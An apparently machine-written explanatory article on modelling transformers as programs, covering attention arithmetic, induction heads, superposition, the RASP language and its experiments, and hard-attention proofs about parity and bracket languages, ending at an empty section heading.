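# Transformers as programs: RASP, Tracr and learned transformer programs

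## How a transformer computes, and why researchers model it as a program

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and processes them all in parallel. The large language models behind current chatbots are transformers. Training sets a transformer's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but doesn't produce a readable account of the procedure the network carries out. Researchers can supply one by describing the network's layers as instructions in a small programming language. The best known of these languages is RASP, a language for attention that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues presented in *Tracr* (2023), converts programs into transformer weights.

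### The residual stream

A transformer receives text as tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The input layer looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) describe in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* In the simplest form of attention, this second vector is the only source of information about the order of the tokens.

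Each position then carries one vector through the whole network. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

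Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position alone. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the update for one position is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) the attention output and f(l) the feed-forward output. After the last layer, a final matrix and a softmax turn the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

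### An attention head, worked in numbers

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, each adding its own output to the residual stream. From the vector at every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

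softmax(s)_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the stream. A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight.

Suppose the input is "a b a" and the residual stream has four slots. The first marks an "a", the second marks a "b", the third holds a number, and the fourth is empty. The three vectors are (1, 0, 10, 0), (0, 1, 20, 0) and (1, 0, 60, 0). The key is the first two slots, the query is the same two slots multiplied by 2.83, and the value is the number in the third slot. At the third position, the query is (2.83, 0), and its dot products with the three keys are 2.83, 0 and 2.83. Transformers divide each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in the key, here 2, which gives scores of 2, 0 and 2.

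| Position | Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 | 7.39 | 0.468 | 10 | 4.68 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 20 | 1.27 |
| 3 | a | 2 | 7.39 | 0.468 | 60 | 28.10 |

The sum is 34.05, and the head writes it into the empty fourth slot at position 3. This is close to 35, the exact average of the numbers at all positions that hold the same letter.

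Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices matter only in pairs. With the scaling folded in, as Lindner and colleagues write it, the pairs are W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d_k and W_OV = W_V W_O, and the whole head becomes

A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ), output = A x W_OV

where x stacks the vectors of all positions and A is the attention pattern, the table of weights. W_QK decides where each position reads. In the example it has a 2 where "a" meets "a" and where "b" meets "b", and zeros elsewhere. W_OV decides what the head copies, and in the example it has a single 1 that carries slot three into slot four. Either matrix can change while the other stays as it is. If one holds the attention pattern fixed, the output is a linear function of the input. A head therefore resembles an instruction with a condition (which pairs of positions match) and an assignment (which variable to copy, and into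 which slot).

An attention head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it chooses where to read separately from what to copy, and the two choices cannot jointly depend on all three words. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this type in trained one-layer models.

A feed-forward layer computes W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It can test or transform an attention head's output. Two neurons are enough to compute ReLU(x − 30) − ReLU(x − 31), which is 0 when x is at most 30 and 1 when x is at least 31, so it turns the 34.05 above into 1, or "yes". Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their toy models, partly because they had had much less success understanding them.

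### Masking, and hard against soft attention

A language model predicts the next token, so no position may use information from later positions. Causal masking enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. In the example, the "b" at position 2 then has only the scores 0 and 2, and the head writes 18.8 there. Without the mask, the head would write 23.2, because its weighted average would include the 60 from position 3.

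Softmax attention is called "soft" because it gives every unmasked position some weight, however poor the match. Theorists often replace it with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the best match. Strobl and colleagues distinguish two main versions by how they handle ties. Leftmost-hard attention takes only the first of the best-scoring positions and would return 10 in the example. Average-hard attention shares the weight equally among them and would return 35. Softmax attention approaches average-hard attention as the scores grow. With a query five times as large, the head returns 34.9997.

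For a head with fixed weights, though, the gap widens as the input gets longer. If a thousand "b"s, each with the value 20, are placed between the two "a"s, the "a"s together hold only about 1.5 per cent of the weight, and the output drops from 34 to about 20. A program that works exactly under hard attention can thus fail on long inputs under softmax. Merrill and others have argued that average-hard attention approximates the behaviour of trained transformers. But proofs about hard attention do not automatically carry over, and *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) states that its results do not apply to softmax.

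### Circuits, induction heads and superposition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a network's internals, the algorithm it carries out. Elhage and colleagues compare this to reconstructing source code from a compiled binary. Researchers disagree about what the field includes. Rai and colleagues count any work that describes a model's internals, and they report complaints that much of the field reinvents older techniques. In this literature, a feature is a human-interpretable property of the input that the network's activations encode, such as "is an animal". A circuit is the part of the network's graph of components and connections that produces a given behaviour.

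The standard example of a circuit is the one behind induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D" again. A head in an early layer has copied the identity of each token into the position after it, so the position of "urs" contains the information that "D" came before. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the new "D" matches that information, so the head attends to "urs" and its W_OV raises the probability of "urs" as the next token. When nothing matches, the head attends to the first token, a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, and does nothing. The induction head depends on the output of the earlier head, and they found induction heads in two-layer models but never in one-layer models.

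Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head only by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, it must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying). They proposed that such heads account for most of a model's in-context learning, meaning its ability to predict tokens late in a text better than early ones. They rate their evidence for small attention-only models as strong and causal, because removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but their evidence for large models is correlational.

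This circuit is easy to read as a two-step program. Many others may not be, because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues estimate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the pressure to use superposition is considerable. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored extra features and tolerated some interference.

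*Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the interference for five feature directions arranged as a regular pentagon in a plane, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are active at once, each at strength 1, a readout along either direction returns 1.31. If only one is active, a readout along its neighbour's direction returns 0.31 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU removes this false signal but also reduces the active feature's readout from 1 to 0.69.

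Unlike the variables in a program, the features in a trained network usually have no name or fixed place, so researchers must estimate them. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the variables the network uses.

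### Parity and balanced brackets

Parity, one of two test tasks that recur throughout this field, is the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) defines it this way, while Strobl and colleagues use "odd" instead. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, and the impossibility proof for hard attention in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) relies on this. The averaging in an attention head is poorly suited to parity because one extra 1 changes the average less as the string gets longer. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 50 bits can compute the share of 1s, which is 0.50 for 25 ones and 0.52 for 26. At 5,000 bits, one extra 1 changes the share by only 0.0002. Strobl and colleagues note that, in practice, transformers fail to learn parity even on strings of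 2 to 50 bits.

Dyck languages consist of correctly balanced brackets, and Dyck-k has k types of bracket. Checking a Dyck-1 string only requires a running count of opening minus closing brackets, which must never fall below zero and must end at zero. Dyck-2 is harder because a correct procedure has to track which bracket opened last. The string "([)]" passes the count for both round and square brackets but is unbalanced, because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. Linguists and computer scientists care about these languages because every context-free language, the class that covers most nested grammars, can be produced from a Dyck language by filtering its strings with a finite automaton and relabelling the symbols.

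### Why a program

Before transformers, the usual network for sequences was the recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads one token at a time and updates a stored state. Its obvious abstract counterpart is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. An automaton that computes parity needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", switches state on every 1 and stays put on every 0, so the string 1011 leaves it in "odd". According to Weiss and colleagues, researchers used this analogy to extract automata from trained RNNs, measure the networks' practical power in terms of automata, and design new RNN variants based on automata.

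Transformers had no such counterpart. Their computation runs through the layers rather than along the input, so a four-layer transformer performs four rounds of attention whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. This is why parity can be trivial for a two-state machine but awkward for a transformer. Earlier theory had addressed what transformers can and cannot compute, but Weiss and colleagues found in it no computational model in which a person could write down a solution and see how many layers and heads it needs. They also cautioned that nobody should expect to write a strong language model or a translation system this way.

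Interpretability gave researchers a separate reason to model transformers as programs. When a researcher claims to have found the algorithm inside a trained network, nobody can check the claim against the true algorithm, because nobody knows what the network learned. Lindner and colleagues thought this lack of ground truth was holding the field back. If researchers build a network from a known program, they can check their findings against that program.

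These two motives have led to several lines of work. Theorists prove which tasks a given language, and the kind of transformer it describes, can express. Experimenters use the languages to predict which tasks transformers will learn, then train networks to test the predictions. Other researchers write compilers that turn a program into transformer weights, or constrain a network during training so that its final weights can be converted to code. Work on extraction tries to recover a program from the weights of an ordinary trained transformer.

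## RASP, a programming language for attention

RASP stands for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss and colleagues designed it as a model of the transformer encoder, which has no causal mask. A RASP program can do almost anything with the values already at one position, but it can move a value to another position only through an operation that imitates an attention head.

### The instructions

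A programmer builds a RASP program from sequence operators, or s-ops. An s-op is a function that takes an input sequence and returns a sequence of the same length. The basic ones are `tokens`, which returns the input, and `indices`, which returns the position numbers, starting from 0. On the input "hey" they return [h, e, y] and [0, 1, 2]. RASP also supplies `length`, which returns [3, 3, 3] here, and it treats a constant such as 1 as an s-op that returns the same value at every position.

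Elementwise operations change the value at each position without using values from other positions. On "hey", `indices + 1` returns [1, 2, 3] and `tokens == "e"` returns [F, T, F]. The conditional operation `tokens if indices % 2 == 0 else "-"` turns "hello" into "h-l-o".

The `select` instruction decides which positions read from which. It takes an s-op of keys k, an s-op of queries q and a comparison p, and returns a selector, a true/false matrix with the entries

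S[i][j] = p(k[j], q[i])

Row i of a selector's matrix marks the positions that position i reads from. With the keys [0, 1, 2], the queries [1, 2, 3] and the comparison "less than", the rows are T F F, T T F and T T T. Programmers can combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not".

The `aggregate` instruction takes a selector and an s-op of values, and averages the marked values in each row. For the selector above and the values [10, 20, 30], it returns [10, 15, 20]. If a row has no marks, the result is a default value, normally 0. If a row has exactly one mark, RASP returns the marked value unchanged, so a program can move letters around without converting them to numbers. The `selector_width` instruction counts the marks in each row, which gives [1, 2, 3] for the same selector.

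Lindner and colleagues match RASP's main instructions to parts of a transformer, and *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) gives the same correspondence. Both describe it as rough.

| RASP | What it does | Transformer part |
|---|---|---|
| s-op | holds one value per position | contents of the residual stream |
| elementwise operation | changes each position's value on its own | feed-forward layer |
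| selector | marks which positions each position reads from | attention pattern |
| `select`, then `aggregate` | averages the values at the marked positions | attention head |
| `selector_width` | counts the marked positions | one or two attention heads, then arithmetic in a feed-forward layer |

A RASP program cannot loop a number of times that depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Its selectors are also pairwise, because an attention score is the dot product of one query and one key. For example, whether position 5 reads from position 2 can depend on the token at position 3 only if an earlier step has copied information about that token to position 5 or position 2.

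In slides from a 2024 talk, Weiss and colleagues show how query and key vectors can reproduce a selector. For a selector in which each of three positions reads from itself and all earlier positions, the keys are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the queries are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The dot product is 1 for selected pairs and 0 for all others, so multiplying the scores by a large enough number makes softmax spread nearly all the weight evenly over the selected positions. This construction uses one vector entry per position, so longer inputs need wider heads.

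### Reverse, histogram and double-histogram

The program that reverses its input has three lines:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On "hey", `length` is [3, 3, 3] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2], so `opp_index` is [2, 1, 0]. The values of `opp_index` are the queries. The first position's query is 2, which matches only the last position's key, so its row has a single T in the last column.

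| Position | Query | h (key 0) | e (key 1) | y (key 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 2 | F | F | T | y |
| e | 1 | F | T | F | e |
| y | 0 | T | F | F | h |

The program needs `length` because RASP compares positions only in pairs, and comparing the first position with one other at a time cannot determine which position is last. RASP therefore computes the length beforehand. It marks position 0 with a 1 and all others with a 0, then averages these values over the whole input at every position. For a three-token input, the values are [1, 0, 0], so the average is 1/3 everywhere, and its inverse is the length, 3.

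A histogram program returns, for each token, the number of times that token occurs in the input. It needs only `same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)` and `selector_width(same_tok)`. On "hello", the selector and its widths are:

| Position | h | e | l | l | o | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | T | F | F | F | F | 1 |
| e | F | T | F | F | F | 1 |
| l | F | F | T | T | F | 2 |
| l | F | F | T | T | F | 2 |
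| o | F | F | F | F | T | 1 |

The output is [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. An attention head cannot count directly, because it only averages, so `selector_width` uses the same trick as `length`. The trick needs one position that every row selects, with a value of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Weiss and colleagues show in another set of slides that a BOS token in front of the input can serve as this position. The program adds the BOS position to every row of the selector, averages the values, takes the reciprocal and subtracts 1 for the BOS token.

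| | BOS | h | e | l | l | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked positions, including BOS | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of the marker | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Inverse, minus 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Without a BOS token, position 0 holds an ordinary letter that may or may not belong in the count. The first head still includes position 0 in every row and subtracts 1, which gives [0, 1, 2, 2, 1] on "hello" and undercounts the "h". A second head checks whether the original selector marked position 0 and returns [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. Adding the two outputs gives the correct counts.

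Double-histogram returns, for each token, how many different tokens occur as often as it does. The program first computes the histogram. It then marks the first appearance of each token, so that it counts repeated tokens only once; on "hello" these marks are [T, T, T, F, T]. Finally, each position selects the first appearances with the same histogram value as its own, and `selector_width` counts them. The letters "h", "e" and "o" each occur once and "l" occurs twice, so the output is [3, 3, 1, 1, 3].

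### From a program to a number of layers and heads

Weiss and colleagues work out how large a transformer a program needs by tracing which steps depend on which. `tokens` and `indices` are available before the first layer. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head in a later layer than those that produced its inputs. An elementwise operation goes into the feed-forward part of the earliest layer in which all its inputs exist, so it adds no layer. Two aggregates in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector.

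Reverse needs two layers with one head each. The head in layer 1 computes an average, which the feed-forward part of that layer inverts to get the length and then uses to compute `opp_index`. The `flip` selector depends on `opp_index`, so its head must be in layer 2. The histogram needs one layer, with one head if there is a BOS token and two if there isn't. In double-histogram, the head that counts each token and the head that finds first appearances can both be in layer 1 because neither depends on the other. The final count takes one head in layer 2.

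The result is an upper bound for the task. A two-layer program for reverse shows that two layers are enough, provided that real layers can carry out its steps, but a better program might need only one. Other researchers had earlier built a transformer by hand that checks two bracket types independently of each other, and the RASP program for the same solution compiles to the same two layers and three heads.

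The RASP tool compiles a program into a diagram of the layers, heads and selectors for a given input. It doesn't produce the actual weights, which Weiss and colleagues left out of scope and listed as still missing in their conference slides. It also doesn't specify how wide the residual stream must be. The researchers had to train transformers to test whether the compiled sizes were right.

### Tests of the predicted sizes

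Weiss and colleagues chose eight tasks for the networks. Four were reverse, double-histogram, and the histogram with and without a BOS token. Two others were sorting tokens alphabetically and listing the distinct tokens from most to least frequent (most-freq). The last two used the bracket languages Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, where the network had to classify the string after every bracket as balanced, still able to become balanced, or already wrong.

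For each task they trained four transformers of the predicted size, with different learning-rate settings, on 50,000 random sequences of up to 100 tokens. They then repeated the training with one head fewer, with one layer fewer, and with one layer fewer but twice the heads and vector width, to separate the effect of depth from size. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash marks a combination that was impossible or missing from the comparison.

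| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Best of four | Average | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.99 | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Histogram with BOS | 1, 1 | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| Histogram without BOS | 1, 2 | 99.97 | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double-histogram | 2, 2 | 99.58 | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.96 | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
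| Most-freq | 3, 2 | 95.99 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Dyck-1 | 2, 1 | 99.67 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Dyck-2 | 3, 1 | 99.85 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

The predicted size was enough for every task except perhaps most-freq. The evidence that this size was necessary is uneven. Reverse is the clearest case, because a one-layer network fails even with extra heads and width. For double-histogram, the extra heads and width raise the one-layer network's accuracy from 40.5 to 83.5 per cent, so lost capacity rather than lost depth caused much of the initial drop. The Dyck networks lose only a few points when made smaller. Also, a smaller network's failure after 100 rounds of training doesn't prove that no network of that size could do the task.

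Sort contradicts the prediction. The RASP program uses two layers and can sort any tokens that have an order. But the training data used an alphabet of only 100 symbols, and one-layer networks learned to sort by counting them, a method called bucket sort. Their heads attended almost evenly to the whole input, which is enough to compute how often each symbol occurs. Those counts determine the output at each position. For example, if the input has three "a"s and two "b"s, the fourth and fifth outputs are "b".

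The three layers and one head in the Dyck-2 row assume an extra instruction, `select_best`, which is not part of RASP. Without it, the program compiles to four layers with up to two heads each. The program works for any number of bracket types, so Weiss and colleagues concluded that transformers can recognise every Dyck-k language. That conclusion depends on how accurately RASP models attention.

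A later experiment weakens the two-layer result for reverse, but only for a narrow range of lengths. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained one-layer models to reverse strings of "a"s and "b"s whose lengths fell within a band of ten, such as 31 to 40. The models reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy inside the band, but failed as soon as the strings were longer and also failed on shorter ones. These were sequence-to-sequence models, which write their output one token at a time, so they differ from the encoders that RASP describes. Still, the result fits the idea that the second layer is needed to reverse strings of arbitrary length. The 2021 experiments could not show this kind of failure because they tested the networks on the same range of lengths as in training.

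### Did the networks learn the program?

High accuracy at the size a RASP program predicts is poor evidence that a network has learned that program. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of their trained networks with the programs' selectors by eye. The patterns matched for one of the eight tasks, the histogram with a BOS token. They matched partially for reverse, as Zavoral and colleagues also report, and not at all for the other six, although five of those six networks scored above 99.5 per cent.

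The head in the histogram network attended to all copies of the current token and to the BOS token, as the counting trick requires. Other researchers had noticed that heads in BERT, a widely used encoder, often attend to separator tokens, and had guessed that these heads were idle. Weiss and colleagues propose that a separator can also serve as the neutral position that makes counting possible, though they demonstrated this only in their own small network.

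In the reverse network, the second layer reproduced the `flip` selector. The program computes the length by attending evenly over the input, but the network's first layer favoured the last position. This would be a sensible shortcut, since the last position's index is the length minus 1. A softmax head can find that position without knowing the length by giving later positions higher scores, but a RASP selector can't do this in one step because its comparison returns only true or false.

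Weiss and colleagues then asked whether a transformer could run the programs even if it didn't find them by itself. For double-histogram, sort and most-freq, they added to the training loss 100 times the squared difference between the network's attention patterns and the program's. After 250 rounds of training, the networks reached 99.9, 99.0 and 99.9 per cent accuracy, and their attention patterns looked similar to the programs' selectors. Gradient descent can therefore reach these solutions when it is given their attention patterns to copy. The rise for most-freq, from 95.99 to 99.9 per cent, may suggest that the program's solution is better than the one the network found alone, but the supervised network also trained two and a half times as long.

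### Sparse attention and the order of the layers

Weiss and colleagues also used RASP to reason about changes to the transformer's design, such as sparse attention. In a standard head, every position can attend to every other, so the computation grows with n², where n is the length of the input. Sparse variants allow attention between only some pairs of positions, which reduces the computation to about n log n or even n. In RASP, this restriction makes some entries of every selector permanently false.

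Weiss and colleagues use the sorting program to argue that restricting attention to fewer pairs of positions can make a transformer less expressive. For each position, the program counts the tokens that must come before the one there, breaking ties by position, and moves the token to the place given by that count. On "hello" the counts are [1, 0, 2, 3, 4], and the output is "ehllo". Sorting n items takes at least on the order of n log n operations, so a transformer that sorts must use at least that many of its n² pairs. In the published version of the paper, they conclude that any variant whose number of pairs grows more slowly than n log n loses expressive power. The argument does not apply to variants that keep n log n pairs.

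Its weak point is the sorting bound, which counts only comparisons between items. A computer that also uses the items' numerical values can sort faster than the bound allows, as Fredman and Willard (1993) showed with a data structure called the fusion tree. Transformers can use values too, because their feed-forward layers compute with them, as in the one-layer networks that learned bucket sort. For a fixed alphabet, a sparse transformer could copy those networks' method using about 2n pairs, by having one position collect the counts from all n positions and all positions then read the counts from it. The loss of power that Weiss and colleagues describe may still be real for some tasks, but the sorting bound doesn't establish it.

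The other design question is the order of the layers. Press, Smith and Levy reported in 2020 that moving feed-forward layers towards the input made language models worse. Putting attention layers early and feed-forward layers late improved them, as long as the two still alternated in the middle. Weiss's slides reproduce a list of these reordered models, all with the same number of parameters, with perplexity (a measure of prediction error) ranging from 22.80 down to 18.12.

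RASP explains well why putting feed-forward layers before the first attention layer hurts performance. At that point, each position has only its own token and index, and a second elementwise operation adds nothing that the first couldn't have done, so feed-forward layers there are mostly wasted. Weiss and colleagues suggest that early attention layers improve performance because they let each position gather a lot of information by simple rules, which later layers can use to form more complicated selectors.

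This second explanation doesn't follow from RASP. In a network with equal numbers of attention and feed-forward layers, any RASP program that fits the improved order also fits the ordinary alternating order. The attention steps stay in sequence, each feed-forward layer between them performs the required operation or does nothing, and the feed-forward layers at the end shrink to one. The alternating order is therefore at least as powerful by RASP's standard, and the improvement must come from something RASP doesn't model, such as the limited capacity of real feed-forward layers or the ease of training.

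### What the language leaves out

RASP reduces graded attention to a yes-or-no choice. The attention head that returned 34.05 on "a b a" becomes a selector that marks both "a"s and returns exactly 35. Weiss and colleagues justify the simplification by citing evidence that trained transformers show attention patterns with nearly equal weights on the chosen positions. But a head can also give one position slightly more weight than another, or pick the best match among several, and RASP has no instruction for either. The proposed `select_best` covers only the choice of a best match. It would score positions by multiplying keys and queries, then keep only the highest-scoring position that a selector has marked. A program could then match the last closing bracket in "(())", for example, to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth in one step.

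A RASP program returns one value at each position. It has no counterpart to the final softmax, which a language model uses to assign a probability to every possible next token. A program can therefore reproduce a model's most likely answer, but not how much more likely that answer was than the alternatives.

The most serious gap is that RASP places no limit on elementwise operations. Weiss and colleagues cite a 1989 theorem by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White that a large enough feed-forward network can approximate practically any function. Neither the theorem nor a RASP program shows how many neurons are needed. Parity is easy to compute in RASP, by counting the 1s with an attention head and taking the remainder after division by 2, but transformers fail to learn it in practice.

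A programmer can take this further by packing the whole input into one number. Let the letters of "hey" be 8, 5 and 25, and multiply each by 100 to the power of its index, which gives 8, 500 and 250,000. Their average over all positions is 83,502.67, and multiplying by the length gives 250,508. Every position now holds this number, whose digits encode the whole word (25, 05, 08), so one elementwise operation can return the letters in reverse or any other order. The average used to compute the length has the same selector, so the two averages can share a head, and under the compilation rules reverse needs only one layer. For the 100-token inputs in the experiments, the packed number would have about 200 digits, far more than an ordinary network's arithmetic can hold. The real one-layer networks scored 23.1 per cent.

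RASP does not forbid such tricks, so its layer counts are informative only for programs that avoid them. Later dialects impose limits. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced RASP-L, a restricted, causal form intended to capture what transformers learn easily. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers and Boolean RASP Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) uses B-RASP, in which every value is either true or false, so a single value cannot hold a whole input.

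## Proofs about what attention can and cannot compute

RASP allows arbitrary elementwise operations, so a RASP program for a task does not prove that a transformer can do it. To prove what transformers can do, theorists first define an idealised transformer by choosing its type of attention, the number of bits for each value, and what information it receives about the order of its input. They then treat a task as a formal language, which is a set of strings, and ask whether the transformer can accept exactly those strings, whatever their length, with one set of weights.

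Many of these proofs compare an idealised transformer with a logic or a small programming language. One half of the proof shows how to turn every program in the language into a transformer, and the other shows how to turn every transformer of the chosen type into a program. Together they show that the transformers and the programs can do exactly the same tasks, so known results about what the language can express also apply to the transformers. The first half alone gives a lower bound on what the transformers can do, and the second alone gives an upper bound.

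### Parity and brackets under hard attention

Michael Hahn proved the earliest limits in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. He assumed leftmost-hard attention, in which each head reads from exactly one position, but placed no other restrictions on the network, so the feed-forward layers could compute any function and the positions could have any encoding. His proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that they draw the attention of every head, which leaves the network's output dependent on very few of the others.

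Suppose every head scores 1s above 0s and breaks ties in favor of the leftmost position. Fixing the first symbol as 1 then makes every head attend to position 1, whatever the rest of the string contains. Heads in a real network score positions differently, so Hahn ranks the positions for each head by the highest score each could reach. He then fixes symbols so that one of the top-ranked positions reaches its highest score. The head can no longer attend to any position ranked below that one, which leaves only a bounded number of possible positions. A probabilistic argument shows that one choice of fixed symbols can do this for all heads in a layer and still leave most of the input free.

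Each vector after the first layer now depends on only a few input symbols, so Hahn removes that layer, treats its output as a new kind of input, and repeats the step on the next layer. If each vector depended on at most c symbols before a step, it depends on at most c(2^c · kH + 1) afterwards, where H is the number of heads and k is a constant chosen large enough for the proof to work. This bound does not depend on the input's length. Once Hahn has removed every layer, the output depends on a bounded number of symbols, while, say, 90 per cent of the input is still free. So in a long enough string, some free bit has no effect on the output. Flipping it changes the parity, so the network is wrong about one of the two strings.

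The same argument shows that the network cannot recognize Dyck-1, and therefore cannot recognize Dyck-2. Hahn fixes the first fifth of the string as opening brackets and the last fifth as closing brackets, so that the few symbols he fixes in between cannot determine whether the string balances. That still depends on the free brackets, most of which have no effect on the network's output.

The bound grows so fast that, even for a two-layer network, the proof applies only to inputs far longer than ordinary strings. With one head per layer and k as low as 10, c rises from 1 to 21 after the first step and to about 440 million after the second.

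It also fails for languages in which a few symbols can determine the answer. A hard-attention head can check that a string consists only of 1s by looking for a 0, since a single 0 rules that out. Similarly, if brackets may nest at most D deep, D + 1 opening brackets in a row make a string invalid wherever they occur. Yao, Peng and colleagues proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) that hard attention with D + 1 layers can recognise correctly nested brackets of any number of types, up to depth D.

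### Why the RASP programs for Dyck-k do not contradict this

The RASP programs for Dyck-k and parity both depend on averaging. A RASP `aggregate` can average over every position in the input, so fixing some symbols doesn't stop the others from contributing to the average. Hahn's proof already allows arbitrary elementwise functions, so averaging is the only reason it doesn't apply to RASP.

RASP's unrestricted elementwise functions matter for Hahn's second result, which concerns softmax attention. If one symbol in an input of length n changes, the final vector changes by at most a constant divided by n. A small change in the input to a feed-forward network with fixed weights causes only a small change in its output. As strings get longer, the network's predictions after an even and an odd number of 1s must therefore converge, and its prediction error on parity approaches that of guessing.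 A RASP elementwise function has no such limit and can return "odd" when the share of 1s is 0.5002 and "even" when it is 0.5000.

This second result limits the network's confidence, but a softmax transformer might still classify every string correctly by a tiny margin. Hahn explained that proving limits on accuracy as strong as those for hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory, so he did not expect to do it with known methods.

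### A hand-built transformer for parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that such a transformer exists by writing down its weights. It has two layers, two heads per layer and vectors with nine entries. Each position i carries the value i/n, where n is the length including a marker at position 0, and a sign that distinguishes even positions from odd ones.

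On the string 10110, n is 6 and the number of 1s, k, is 3. A head in the first layer averages over all positions and obtains k/n = 3/6 and, from the marker, 1/n = 1/6. The feed-forward layer at position i then computes

[max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 · max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)] / n

which is 1/n where i equals k and 0 everywhere else. This turns a question about a count into a question about a position. Position 3 now carries a mark, and the second layer only has to find out whether the marked position is odd. One of its heads favours odd positions and the other favours even ones.

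| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | marker | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mark after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight, odd head | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Weight, even head | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The odd head returns 0.049 and the even head 0.007. The difference is positive, so the network outputs "odd" with probability 0.511. Chiang and Cholak ran the construction on strings of up to 1,000 symbols without errors. But for even n the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n², and at n = 1,000 the probability of the correct answer is only about 0.5000004.

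Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed variance, can restore the confidence by making the difference large, however small it was. In practice, though, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the difference vanish again on long strings. Chiang and Cholak concluded that confidence is probably not a useful measure of expressive power, because it can depend on such small details.

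### B-RASP and the star-free languages

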